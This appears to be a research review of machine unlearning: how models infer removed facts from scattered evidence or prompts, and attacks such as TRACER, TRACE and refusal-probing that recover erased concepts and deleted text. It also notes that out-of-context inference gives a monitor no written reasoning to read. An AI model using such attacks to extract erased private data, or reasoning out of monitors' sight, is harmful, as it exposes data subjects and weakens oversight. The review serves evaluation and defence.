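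Part of the benefit came from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues expanded the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, effectiveness rose from 0.555 to 0.716, compared with 0.883 for the cut. About half of the cut's original advantage therefore came from its larger forget set. With the four other unlearning methods they tested, the share was between a third and three quarters. The choice of facts still helped in every case, but the cut left less local knowledge intact than the targets-only set of the same size.

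DUMIC became less effective as the number of facts to remove grew. On Qwen, the average over five unlearning methods was 0.991 with 50 targets, 0.915 with 100 and 0.729 with 200. The worst method fell from 0.996 to 0.485. However, the researchers added targets in order of how many supporting paths they had, so the number of paths per target changed along with the size of the set. They suggest the search found a smaller share of the paths for the added targets. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of unlearning more facts at once.

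The results also depend on how the developer trains the model. With LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, unlearning only the targets often increased Qwen's confidence in the supporting facts. NPO with a retain term scored −0.377, and adding the cut raised this only to −0.051, meaning that the supporting paths were still slightly stronger on average than before unlearning.

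### What the effectiveness score measures

The score measures whether the model has become less confident in the supporting facts, without testing the target itself. DUMIC trains the model on some of those same facts, which makes the test partly circular, although the paths come from the reference graph and include some that the search didn't find. A higher score doesn't directly show that the model, or someone using it, can no longer deduce that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

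Averaging over paths also hides failures, because an observer needs only one intact path to deduce the target. A target with nine of its ten paths broken scores 0.9 but is still deducible. On Gemma, the reference graph had about 28 supporting paths per target. If each path were either fully intact or fully broken, a score of 0.583 would mean roughly 12 intact paths for a typical target, and even a score of 0.95 would mean one or two. A developer could instead report the share of targets with no usable path, which would match the definition of deep unlearning more closely.

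Counting every wrong answer as a success can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. When Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma, effectiveness was 1.000, but local knowledge and reasoning both scored 0.000. The model still scored 0.738 on a general-knowledge test, compared with 0.760 before unlearning. That test ranks the probabilities the model assigns to given answers, while the reasoning test requires the model to write its own. This suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers, which can happen without forgetting the facts.

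A wrong answer to one question is weak evidence of forgetting, even in a working model. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested 13 unlearning methods and found that models often still answered when the question was reworded or reversed, or when it used the unlearned fact as a step towards another answer. A supporting path that appears broken in a multiple-choice test may therefore still work when the question is asked differently.

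### Tests that ask for the target

A more direct test is to ask the unlearned model to work out the target. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) does this for assistants that store information about their users. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete an inferred detail, how long they have lived in their home. The assistant is then asked for that detail and told to combine where the user lives with when they moved in.

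Many tests with multi-step questions use the unlearned fact as a premise instead of asking for it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France and is then asked on which continent he held citizenship. The answer "Europe" suggests that the model still has the fact, but an observer can't infer the country from it.

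Questions that require reasoning are still a useful check on whether unlearning was superficial. Qian and colleagues found that unlearning with Task Vector on Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy by 63.5% on questions that require chaining two facts together, but by only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) found that direct questions make forgetting look more complete. On their scale, where 1 is complete forgetting, NPO scored 0.635 on direct questions and 0.406 on questions that required two or three steps.

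Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, measured whether the model's answers revealed the target. Their method, like DUMIC, extends unlearning to supporting material. It links training examples that share names, relations or values, or that have similar wording or effects on the model, and unlearns each target's linked examples less strongly than the target. For GPT-2 Medium on TOFU's invented biographies, this lowered the share of prompts that produced something close to the target from about 93% to 47%. The measure is closer to what an observer would care about, but it doesn't distinguish deduction from memory, because some prompts asked for the target directly or in other words and the model may have remembered it.

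The clearest attempt to make models reconstruct what they had unlearned is *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Three models unlearned 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, and then had to write programs that solved a problem for each algorithm within a time limit. Without hints, the models' average success rates were 30.1%, 6.6% and 35.2%. No model ever solved the problem for nine of the algorithms.

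Success doesn't prove that a model worked the algorithm out, because unlearning may have left some of it in memory, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Failure doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because preventing models from writing an algorithm's name, without unlearning anything, lowered success rates by 19% to 39%. A good enough programmer can also reinvent an algorithm, whereas nobody can deduce a person's birthplace unless other facts indicate it. One way to rule out memory is to train a model without the target from the start, as studies of inference from scattered training documents do.

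### Missing paths and facts from outside the model

A minimum cut breaks every path in the graph, but it breaks a path that the search missed only if that path passes through one of the removed facts. On Gemma, DUMIC's search ended with 1,376 supporting paths, while the reference graph contained 2,794. The search found at least one path for 93 of the 100 targets, so it had no supporting facts to remove for the other seven. Without the Jacobian lens, it ended with only 828 paths and covered 76 targets. The reference graph may also be incomplete, because it includes only relationships drawn from the books.

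An observer may also know facts that the developer can't remove. For example, if anyone can look up that Arthur is Ginny's father, deleting that fact from the model doesn't stop an observer from using it, so the calculation should treat it as impossible to cut. The minimum cut in the example then removes the links between Ron and Arthur, Ron and Molly, and Bill and Ginny, and its total weight rises from 1.4 to 1.8. If every fact on a path is public, no cut can break the path, but an observer can then deduce the target without the model.

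An observer can also infer an erased fact by combining what the model retains with outside facts. If the model still gives Ron's home address and a public record lists the same address for Ginny, an observer can guess that they are related. A search of the model would miss this path because only Ron's address is in the model. To prevent such guesses, a developer would need to anticipate what observers know, much as someone de-identifying a document must consider which quasi-identifiers appear in other records.

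Removing more and more of the facts from which an erased concept can be deduced eventually damages unrelated knowledge. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that describes a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can describe a big, striped cat and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove ideas such as "striped", which the model needs for zebras. Retraining without any mention of tigers wouldn't help, because the model would still learn the other ideas.

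Deep unlearning therefore conflicts with the reference-model standard. A reference model trained without the sentence about Camila's child could still name her husband and Wyatt's father. A deeply unlearned model must have lost at least one of these facts, which brings it closer to the no-advantage standard but makes it differ from the reference model. An observer who notices that an otherwise accurate model can't name Wyatt's father may suspect that someone removed the fact on purpose.

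## Inferring facts left out of the training data

A developer can delete the target from the training data and train a new model from scratch instead of editing a trained one. If the deletion is complete, the new model is a reference model by construction and has learned nothing from the deleted documents. It may still produce the target by inferring it from other documents during training or from clues in a user's prompt.

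### The Paris experiment

In the invented Flores family, two retained facts and a rule were enough to deduce the missing fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied a case where the evidence was spread across many more facts. They gave code names to five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between each coded city and 500 known ones. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and they added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances. The model's standing instructions included the fact that the codes stood for real cities, but no training example identified them.

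One example puts "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney. By itself, this only places the city somewhere on a circle nearly 19,000 km long. To see how more distances narrow it down, describe each city by an arrow of length 1 pointing to it from the centre of the Earth. Let $u$ be the arrow for the unknown city, $k_i$ the arrow for a known one, $d_i$ the distance between them and $R$ the Earth's radius. Then

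$$u \cdot k_i = \cos(d_i / R)$$

This is a linear equation in the three coordinates of $u$, so exact distances from three known cities are usually enough to find the unknown one. More distances help average out errors. The training data therefore determine the answer, but we can't infer from the equations how GPT-3.5 reached it.

When asked which city a code stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs with different codes. Random guessing among the five cities would be right 20% of the time. The models also assigned a 57% probability to the correct local food when the other options came from nearby countries, although the training examples never mentioned food.

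Treutlein and colleagues call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, where "out of context" means that the prompt contains none of the evidence. When a model reasons over text in its prompt, anyone monitoring it can read the same text, and the model often writes out its steps. Here the model had learned the evidence into its weights during training and answered without any written reasoning, so a monitor would see only a question about a code and the answer "Paris".

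The researchers also put up to 200 of the distance and direction examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without this fine-tuning, but it did no better than the baseline. They concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably identified the cities during training rather than recalling individual distances when asked. However, the comparison favours fine-tuning, because fine-tuning used about 5,000 examples per city and the model with examples in its prompt was not allowed to write out its reasoning.

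### Five tasks and their controls

The city task was one of five, which differ in how much each training example reveals.

| Task | Each training example | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | One distance or direction | Which city a code stands for | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | The coin's bias | Better than chance at which side a coin favoured, but couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones |
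| Functions | Mostly one input and its output | The rule, such as $x + 14$ | Defined most simple rules, but struggled with ones like $3x + 2$ |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than chance |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

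A model might get a question about a coded city right only because it answers "Paris" to every such question. To control for this in free-form answers, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave the correct answer for one code when asked about others. For multiple-choice questions about cities, they tested the model before fine-tuning as a comparison. They did not train the models on the types of question used in the tests, except for some questions about combining functions.

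The coin task shows how little a single document needs to contain. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time, and we want to tell which with at most a 10% chance of error. In a normal distribution, 10% of cases are more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the number of flips required is about

$$\left(\frac{1.28\,\left(\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} + \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}\right)}{0.8 - 0.7}\right)^2 \approx 121$$

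When asked about the coin's bias, all the models favoured 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly. From the strength of this preference, the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models were trained on. A filter that checks documents one at a time would find nothing to remove, because a single coin flip doesn't reveal the bias.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 could often define $x - 1$ but never $x + 5$, where it tended to give a slightly different constant. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks the researchers gave it. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore used only famous cities, so the 56% probably overstates how well GPT-3.5 would identify an obscure one.

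The experiment also made inference easier than it would be in ordinary training. Each city had thousands of examples in a uniform format under one code, whereas hints in real documents are mixed with irrelevant material. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

### Newer models and a possible explanation

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a model with downloadable weights, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. The model showed almost no inference when they trained every layer with LoRA, but when they trained a single layer, it often identified the function $3x + 2$ and had some success with cities. They suggest that training every layer lets the model overfit to the examples. A model's failure to infer something may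 therefore depend on the training method as well as the model's capability.

Wang and colleagues also found that the single-layer training added nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the text was. Training such a vector directly, and adding it only where the code name appeared, produced the same kind of inference. They suggest that the base model already represents a concept like Tokyo, and that training steers the code name towards it. However, the trained vectors for functions bore little resemblance to the obvious candidate for such a steering vector, the difference between the activations for the real function and those for its code name.

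If this explanation is right, the Paris experiment is more informative about missing facts than about missing concepts. The model had already learned about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it. A private fact such as a person's birthplace similarly links a name to a place the model has learned about. A model that had never learned about Paris would have no representation of it to steer towards, though it might still describe a large city in northern France.

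Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, split the evidence between the training data and the prompt. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation of an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing three invented chatbots. "Pangolin" always replies in German, "Albatross" gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and "Axolotl" uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no sample replies. The researchers then put sample replies in the prompt, as though the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

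GPT-4o identified the chatbot as "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time after seeing replies in German. It gave that name 49% of the time without seeing any replies, so the German text strengthened an existing preference. Sample replies from the other two chatbots didn't lead it to the right names, and for Axolotl they made the right answer less likely. The results for GPT-4o mini did not support abduction.

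In a second test, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds to use more words beginning with vowels. The version previously trained on the chatbot descriptions used as many of these words after four rounds as a version without that training did after seven. It also called itself Axolotl more often than before for the first five rounds, but this effect then disappeared.

This evidence is weak, but the situation is realistic. An observer with a sample of someone's writing could give it to a model that has learned only descriptions of people and ask who wrote it. In both this study and Treutlein and colleagues' study, the more capable model did better. Much stronger models have appeared since, so we can't conclude that current models would fail where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini did.

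### What slips through a filter

A filtered model may also produce the target because the filter missed something. History models, trained only on text from before a chosen date, offer a convenient test because every later event should be missing from their training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

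In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested their own model, TypewriterLM, along with talkie and three other models on 1,744 historical events. No model correctly explained and dated more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. When the date didn't have to be right, the highest rate was 0.9%.

These low rates are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem, because most of the models also knew little about events before their cutoff. The version of TypewriterLM that scored best on the strict measure recalled 20.3% of earlier events and 0.6% of later ones when dates weren't required. If it recalls leaked events as readily as permitted ones, the leaked text covers about $0.6 / 20.3$, or 3%, of the later events. The true share could be higher, since a model is less likely to recall an event from one or two stray documents than one covered in many books.

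When a model whose training data was filtered by date states a later fact, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model inferred the fact or learned it from text the filter missed. Luo and colleagues settled this for two of TypewriterLM's answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, by searching the training data. They traced both to volumes of long-running series that the library had catalogued under the year the series began, which was before 1913.

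### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Even a perfect filter controls only what a model learns in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their strongest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but scored at roughly chance level on the removed subject when the test didn't show the answer options together. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word pieces) of relevant text.

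The researchers then had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of scientific papers. When the prompt included the summary containing the answer, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one, even though they had not learned the subject in training. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations on a chosen subject, largely stopped them from using the summaries. No model withstood an attack that combined further training with a summary in the prompt.

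Shumailov and colleagues use the term "ununlearning" for the return of missing knowledge through the prompt, whether the model never learned it or a developer removed it. They argue that developers who want to prevent certain outputs must therefore also filter prompts and answers. They add that a refusal can help a malicious user by indicating which requests are worth pursuing.

Their paper contains no experiments, and *Deep Ignorance* confirms only the easier part of the argument. Its prompts contained the answers, and the researchers had asked Claude to write questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the summary. The tiger example is harder because the user supplies only a description, which the model has to combine with what it already knows. Talkie, whose training text predates digital computers, provides a modest example of this. After seeing a few Python functions in its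 prompt, it wrote a function to decode a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding function to a minus. However, Levine and colleagues note that all the correct programs by their history models were either one line long or small changes to an example.

### When a reference model can infer the target

If a reference model can infer the target, an erased model that matches it perfectly can do so too. Let $q$ be an observer's chance of guessing the target without a model, $r$ the chance with a reference model and $p$ the chance with the erased model. Suppose that no test gives a positive result for one of these models more than $\varepsilon$ more often than for the other. Asking for the target and checking the answer is one such test, so

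$$|p - r| \le \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad p - q \ge (r - q) - \varepsilon$$

An observer who knows the five possible cities but not the distances guesses correctly with probability $q = 0.2$. With the reference model, which was trained on the distances but never on the statement that City 50337 is Paris, the probability is $r = 0.56$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the erased model raises the observer's chance by at least 0.35, so it clearly fails the no-advantage standard even though it meets the reference-model standard almost exactly.

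If the distances are public, however, the observer could solve the equations without a model, so $q$ would be close to 1 and the model would add almost nothing. Inference from scattered evidence is therefore a greater concern when the training data are private, as with hospital records, or when finding and combining the evidence would take more skill or time than the observer has.

### Ordinary competence and the purpose of erasure

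A model that works out a fact from permitted evidence is being competent, and the erasure method is not at fault, provided that a reference model names Paris just as often. Whether the inference still matters depends on why the developer removed the target.

Retraining a model without a person's data resolves a privacy complaint about the use of that data, but not one about what strangers can find out about the person. Shumailov and colleagues limit their criticism to content control and exclude privacy.

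In copyright disputes, where an output came from matters more, because the complaint is usually about copying. A developer who can show that a model never trained on a novel has a good answer to the charge of using it without permission. That doesn't settle whether the model is allowed to produce a recognizable character from the novel, the way CommonCanvas produced Mickey Mouse.

Hazardous instructions are equally dangerous whether a model memorized or inferred them, so the useful comparison is with what the user could do without the model, rather than with a reference model. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find a dangerous document through a search tool could also read it directly, which limits how much the model adds. They also see a use for filtered models in hosted services, where a provider could keep hazardous material out of the weights and supply it in the prompt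 only to users it trusts. The provider couldn't enforce this restriction once the weights were public.

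## Identifying erased concepts from model weights and outputs

A developer who publishes a model with concepts erased may want to keep the list of those concepts secret, especially if it includes people the developer chose to protect. If the base model is public, anyone can compare its weights with those of the published model. Deng and colleagues built an attack called TRACER that uses this comparison to identify the erased concepts within seconds.

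### From changed weights to a word

TRACER first subtracts each weight matrix $W$ in the base model from its counterpart $W'$ in the erased model:

$$\Delta W = W' - W$$

In an edited cross-attention layer, a word with embedding $x$ used to produce the output $Wx$ and now produces $W'x$, so the edit shifts the output for that word by $\Delta W x$. The squared size of this shift is

$$\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2 = x^\top M x, \qquad M = \Delta W^\top \Delta W$$

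$M$ is the Gram matrix of the difference. It measures how much the edit changes the output for each possible input, but not what the output becomes. Matrices that take the same input can have outputs of different lengths, so their differences can't always be added, but their Gram matrices can. TRACER adds the Gram matrices, and can rescale them first so that a heavily edited matrix doesn't dominate the sum. Deng and colleagues call this sum, $G$, the erasure footprint.

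The simplest edit is a single outer product, $\Delta W = u v^\top$, where $v$ has length 1. It changes the output only to the extent that the input points along $v$. A candidate word whose embedding $x$ also has length 1 then accounts for the following share of the footprint:

$$\frac{x^\top M x}{\operatorname{tr}(M)} = \frac{\lVert u \rVert^2 (v \cdot x)^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2} = \cos^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $v$, and the trace $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the footprint's total strength. A word with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.81, and one with a cosine of 0.1 scores 0.01.

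UCE makes exactly this kind of edit when it erases one name. If $c$ is the name's embedding, $c^*$ is the substitute's and $P$ is the list of concepts to preserve, setting the derivative of the UCE formula to zero gives

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{old}}\,(c^{*} - c)\,(A^{-1}c)^\top, \qquad A = c c^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top$$

provided that $A$ has an inverse. The input direction is $A^{-1}c$, which is the erased name's embedding adjusted to spare the preserved concepts. It doesn't depend on the substitute, so redirecting "Kelly McKernan" to "sky" instead of "art" would not hide the name.

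TRACER encodes a candidate by inserting it into five short prompts, such as "a photo of a church", and averaging the inputs that the edited matrix receives. Embeddings of different words have a lot in common, so many words would score highly against almost any edit. TRACER can therefore shrink the directions that the whole vocabulary shares before rescaling each embedding to length 1. Shrinking them raised the share of targets it found from 76.8% to 100% in models from which ESD had erased five objects.

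### Several concepts and when to stop

For a set $S$ of candidates, the coverage score is the share of the footprint that lies within the space their embeddings span:

$$\phi(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_S\, G\, P_S)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)}$$

$P_S$ is the projection onto that space. With a single candidate and a single outer product, this is the squared cosine again.

Suppose a developer erased "church" and "violin", leaving a footprint with two perpendicular directions that carry 60% and 40% of its strength. If each name's embedding points exactly along its own direction, "church" scores 0.6 and "violin" scores 0.4. The developer did not erase "chapel", but its embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with the church direction and no overlap with the violin direction, so it scores $0.6 \times 0.81 \approx 0.49$. Taking the two highest scores would therefore give "church" and "chapel", missing "violin".

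TRACER avoids this mistake by choosing one candidate at a time and scoring the rest by how much coverage they would add. Once it has chosen "church", "chapel" adds nothing and "violin" adds 0.4. It also drops names that contain a chosen name or form part of one. Deng and colleagues also tried ranking all the candidates just once. After ESD had erased five objects, this single ranking found 56.4% of the targets, compared with 100% when candidates were chosen one at a time.

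The attacker doesn't know how many concepts to look for, so TRACER also measures how far the best remaining candidate stands out:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{median score}}{\text{75th percentile} - \text{median score}}$$

While targets remain, one of them usually stands out. If the confidence starts at 40 and falls to 38, 35, 4 and 3.5 after successive choices, the largest proportional drop follows the third choice, so TRACER reports three concepts. Sometimes the confidence rises at first, because removing the strongest target makes the others easier to detect. If it rises in at least seven of the first eight steps, TRACER instead stops at the first drop in log confidence that is at least 30% as large as the largest. Without this exception, it identified the exact set of five objects in only 64% to 80% of models, depending on the erasure method.

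The rule always reports at least one concept, even if the developer only fine-tuned the model for another purpose, so an observer would need some other reason to think that the developer had erased anything. Deng and colleagues didn't test the rule on models fine-tuned only for other purposes.

### How often TRACER is right

In the main test, an answer counted as correct only if it listed every erased object and nothing else. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER was right every time for 10 of the 12 erasure methods, including UCE with 20 objects erased at once. It scored 94% on the other two, ESD with five objects erased and ConceptPrune with ten. Results were similar for two newer image generators and two video generators, where the lowest score was 90%. Deng and colleagues tested only numbers of erased objects at which each erasure method still worked reliably.

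On models from which ESD had erased five objects, the full TRACER method scored 94% in the main test and 100% in a separate test of its components. This small difference suggests that the perfect scores depend somewhat on the sample of models.

ESD's training involves randomness, but the weight changes still have enough in common to identify the target, which answers a question that document redaction left open. A method can remove a concept thoroughly and still reveal which one it removed. TRACER also identified the targets every time when STEREO had erased one concept or three, although STEREO was among the best methods at stopping a model from completing partial pictures.

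Deng and colleagues also compared TRACER with two other ways of ranking 1,000 object names. Image comparison generates pictures of every candidate with both the base model and the erased model and looks for the largest decline. The other adapts a membership-inference test and looks for the candidate whose sample pictures the erased model predicts much worse than the base model does. Deng and colleagues gave all three methods the true number of erased concepts. Each row of the table shows the average percentage of targets found across 50 erased models.

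| Erasure method | Concepts erased | TRACER | Image comparison | Adapted membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1 | 100 | 82.0 | 42.0 |
| ESD | 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| ESD | 5 | 100 | 16.2 | 4.8 |
| UCE | 1 | 100 | 92.0 | 60.0 |
| UCE | 3 | 100 | 68.7 | 24.0 |
| UCE | 5 | 100 | 36.6 | 14.0 |

The image-comparison method needs no access to the erased model's weights, so its results matter for hosted services. When a provider has erased a single concept from a public base model, a user with a list of 1,000 names could probably find it by requesting pictures of each. The method works much less well when several concepts have been erased. One likely reason is that erasure also damages related concepts, which then look like targets.

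### What the attack requires

TRACER needs the weights of both models and a vocabulary that includes the target concept. It also requires an erasure method that edits the weights, so it doesn't work if the developer relies on inference-time suppression. Fine-tuning the model on other material after the erasure would add unrelated changes to the difference between the two sets of weights, and it is unknown how much this would obscure the erased concept.

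A vocabulary that covers everyday objects is easy to assemble. Deng and colleagues built one with 73,406 entries from a spelling dictionary and a list of object names. Personal names are harder to cover because most people aren't in a dictionary. An attacker can add a list of artists or politicians, and an extension of TRACER builds phrases of up to three words. The extension uses only words that the text encoder stores as a single unit, so it would miss an unusual surname that the encoder splits into pieces. If the true name isn't among the candidates, the best match will be wrong, as can happen when someone guesses a redacted name from the width of the gap in a PDF.

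The experiments don't test the attack's most worrying use, which is identifying a person whose face has been erased. The main tests use 20 object classes, such as zebra, pizza and violin. An appendix reports equally strong results for artists' styles, with a lowest score of 92% when ESD erased ten styles together. Deng and colleagues left out people's faces because the erasure methods they tried also damaged unrelated pictures, so the weight changes would reflect more than the target. TRACER could plausibly identify a protected person if the name were on its list, but nobody has shown this.

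### Rebuilding deleted text from two language models

Comparing two language models can reveal whole passages. *TRACE* (2026), a separate attack despite the similar name, starts from the embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for each token. In many models, unlearning changes the entries only for tokens in the texts used for unlearning, so the changed entries give a list of words from those texts, much like the index reporters used to fill in the redacted deposition.

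The attack then assembles sentences from these tokens one at a time, looking for text that the base model finds natural and the unlearned model finds strange. It measures this with perplexity, which is low for text that a model expects. Each partial sentence gets the score

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{base}}}{(\text{PPL}_{\text{base}})^{A}}$$

where the exponent $A$ grows with the length of the sentence. With $A = 2$, a deleted sentence whose perplexity rose from 2 to 40 would score 9.5, while an ordinary sentence that went from 5 to 6 would score 0.04.

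After gradient ascent removed eight TOFU examples from Llama 2 7B, the attack reproduced 95% of them with every word in order. Ranking sentences by the base model's perplexity alone reproduced 29%. The attack still reproduced 71% when the developer removed 128 examples at once. With a small model, TinyLlama, it reproduced between 68% and 79% across six unlearning methods.

The base model already contained these texts, so the comparison mainly helps find the deleted ones among everything else the model has memorized. The results also depend on how well the model memorized the texts. Each model normally trained on them five times. For TinyLlama on news sentences, cutting this to four reduced exact reconstruction from 76% to 51%. A text that a model had seen only once would probably be much harder to reconstruct.

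### Detecting that a language model was unlearned

An observer with only the later model may first want to know whether anything was unlearned from it. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to distinguish an original model's answers from those of its unlearned version. It tested two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU. RMU pushes the model's internal activations towards a random vector when the model reads the unwanted material.

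The target was dangerous knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark. The researchers gave each model three kinds of prompt: WMDP questions, exam questions on other subjects from the MMLU benchmark, and everyday conversation from UltraChat. A small neural network then classified each answer, using either the text or the model's final activations before it output a word. The table gives the accuracy for text, as listed on the summary site Paper Notes, where guessing would be right half the time.

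| Model and method | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) | UltraChat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 99–100 | 99–100 | 99–100 |

NPO is easy to detect because it changes the model's writing in general. RMU makes smaller changes, and on Zephyr-7B the classifier was right for only 54% of MMLU answers, barely better than chance. When the classifier had access to activations, its accuracy on unrelated prompts was generally above 90%, even for RMU. Erasure was easier to detect from text in larger models, and most current models are probably larger than the ones tested.

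Combining judgements of several answers can also raise accuracy. If each judgement of an UltraChat answer were independently right 67.6% of the time, a majority vote over 25 answers would be right about 97% of the time. In practice the errors are probably correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

The classifier recognized unlearning from unrelated prompts only if its training data included such prompts. When Chen and colleagues trained it on WMDP answers alone, its accuracy on Llama's MMLU answers fell from 78.9% to 51.8%. An observer without the original model would have to train the classifier on other models, which worked well in some combinations and poorly in others. The conference poster by Chen and colleagues describes the transfer between models as strong generalization, but Paper Notes reports that classifiers trained on Llama transferred poorly.

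A classifier trained only on original and unlearned models may have learned to recognize further training of any kind. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that ordinary updates also change a model's internal activations. A stricter test would include models fine-tuned for harmless purposes. Detecting that a model has undergone unlearning also does not by itself identify what was unlearned, although Chen and colleagues report that simple statistics on a model's outputs could often be used to determine whether a given question belonged to the forget set.

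### Finding the forgotten questions by asking

Many unlearning methods train a model to decline questions about the target, so its refusals can identify what the developer removed. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji et al., 2026) presents an attack that exploits this using only the model's written answers. In one example, a clinical assistant has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. The assistant may never state the link, but a refusal that occurs only for that patient and that treatment reveals it.

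The attacker starts with questions that the developer did not remove. The software extracts names and question templates, such as "Where was … born?", from these questions and first tries many combinations. It keeps estimates of how likely each name is to be the target and how informative each template is. A refusal raises the estimate for the name, but a template that produces refusals for every name counts for less. The software then asks mostly about the most likely names, with some randomness so that the search doesn't settle too early. Finally, it puts the chosen name into every template and keeps the questions that the model refuses.

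Au and colleagues tested this on three models, three unlearning methods and three datasets. When the developer had unlearned facts about a single target, the attack identified that target in every run. It then recovered an average of 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the dataset. A question counted as recovered if a language model judged that it had the same topic as a forgotten one, even if the wording differed.

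The attack recovered erased questions even when unlearning had suppressed the answers well. On PISTOL, a dataset of relations between pairs of names, models unlearned with NPO gave answers that shared no words with the erased ones, so they would have received a perfect score on a standard test of forgetting. The attack still recovered 96% of the questions.

Between 32% and 42% of the recovered questions were false alarms, because models also refuse questions close to the target. Au and colleagues consider this acceptable, since an attacker mainly wants to miss nothing. But a false alarm could also harm people by linking the wrong patient to HIV treatment. False alarms also explain why asking every possible question on PISTOL identified the right pair in only 89% of runs, which made it less reliable than the guided search.

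The reported savings in queries are partly due to the choice of baseline. On TOFU, the attack needed 2,488 queries on average when it could stop early. Au and colleagues compare this with the 804,138 queries needed to try 223 names in 3,606 templates, but most of those templates are rewordings of one another, and the attack used only 30 templates. Trying every name in all 30 would take 6,690 queries, so guided search saves about 63% rather than 99.7%. On PISTOL, the templates were distinct from the start, and the search used about a twentieth of the possible queries.

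Like TRACER, the attack has to infer the number of targets, but it does this less well. When a developer had unlearned two names, it always ranked both at the top, but for one pair of TOFU authors it reported exactly two names in only four of nine runs. The attack also depends on the target appearing in some of the retained questions. If the developer had removed every mention of a person, the name would not be on the attacker's list. The attacker would then need candidates from another source, such as the supplied pool of items used in the tests in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025).

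### Hiding the trace

The most direct defence is to keep the base model private. *TRACE* recommends strict limits on access to old versions, which companies often keep to audit a model or undo an update. A developer who started from a public model like Stable Diffusion can't use this defence. Secrecy may also not be enough, since *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies ways to infer the forgotten class with access only to the unlearned classifier.

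Developers can also try to disguise the change in the weights. *TRACE* tested several ways of doing this, mostly with little success:

- Adding strong random noise during unlearning reduced the share of deleted text that the attack recovered from TinyLlama from 88% to 41%. The noise also weakened the unlearning.
- Discarding all but the largest 1% of each update left the share at 82% and undid most of the unlearning.
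- Compressing the weights of Llama 2 7B to four bits made no difference to the number of texts reproduced exactly.
- Further training on retained data helped somewhat, and more so with more data.

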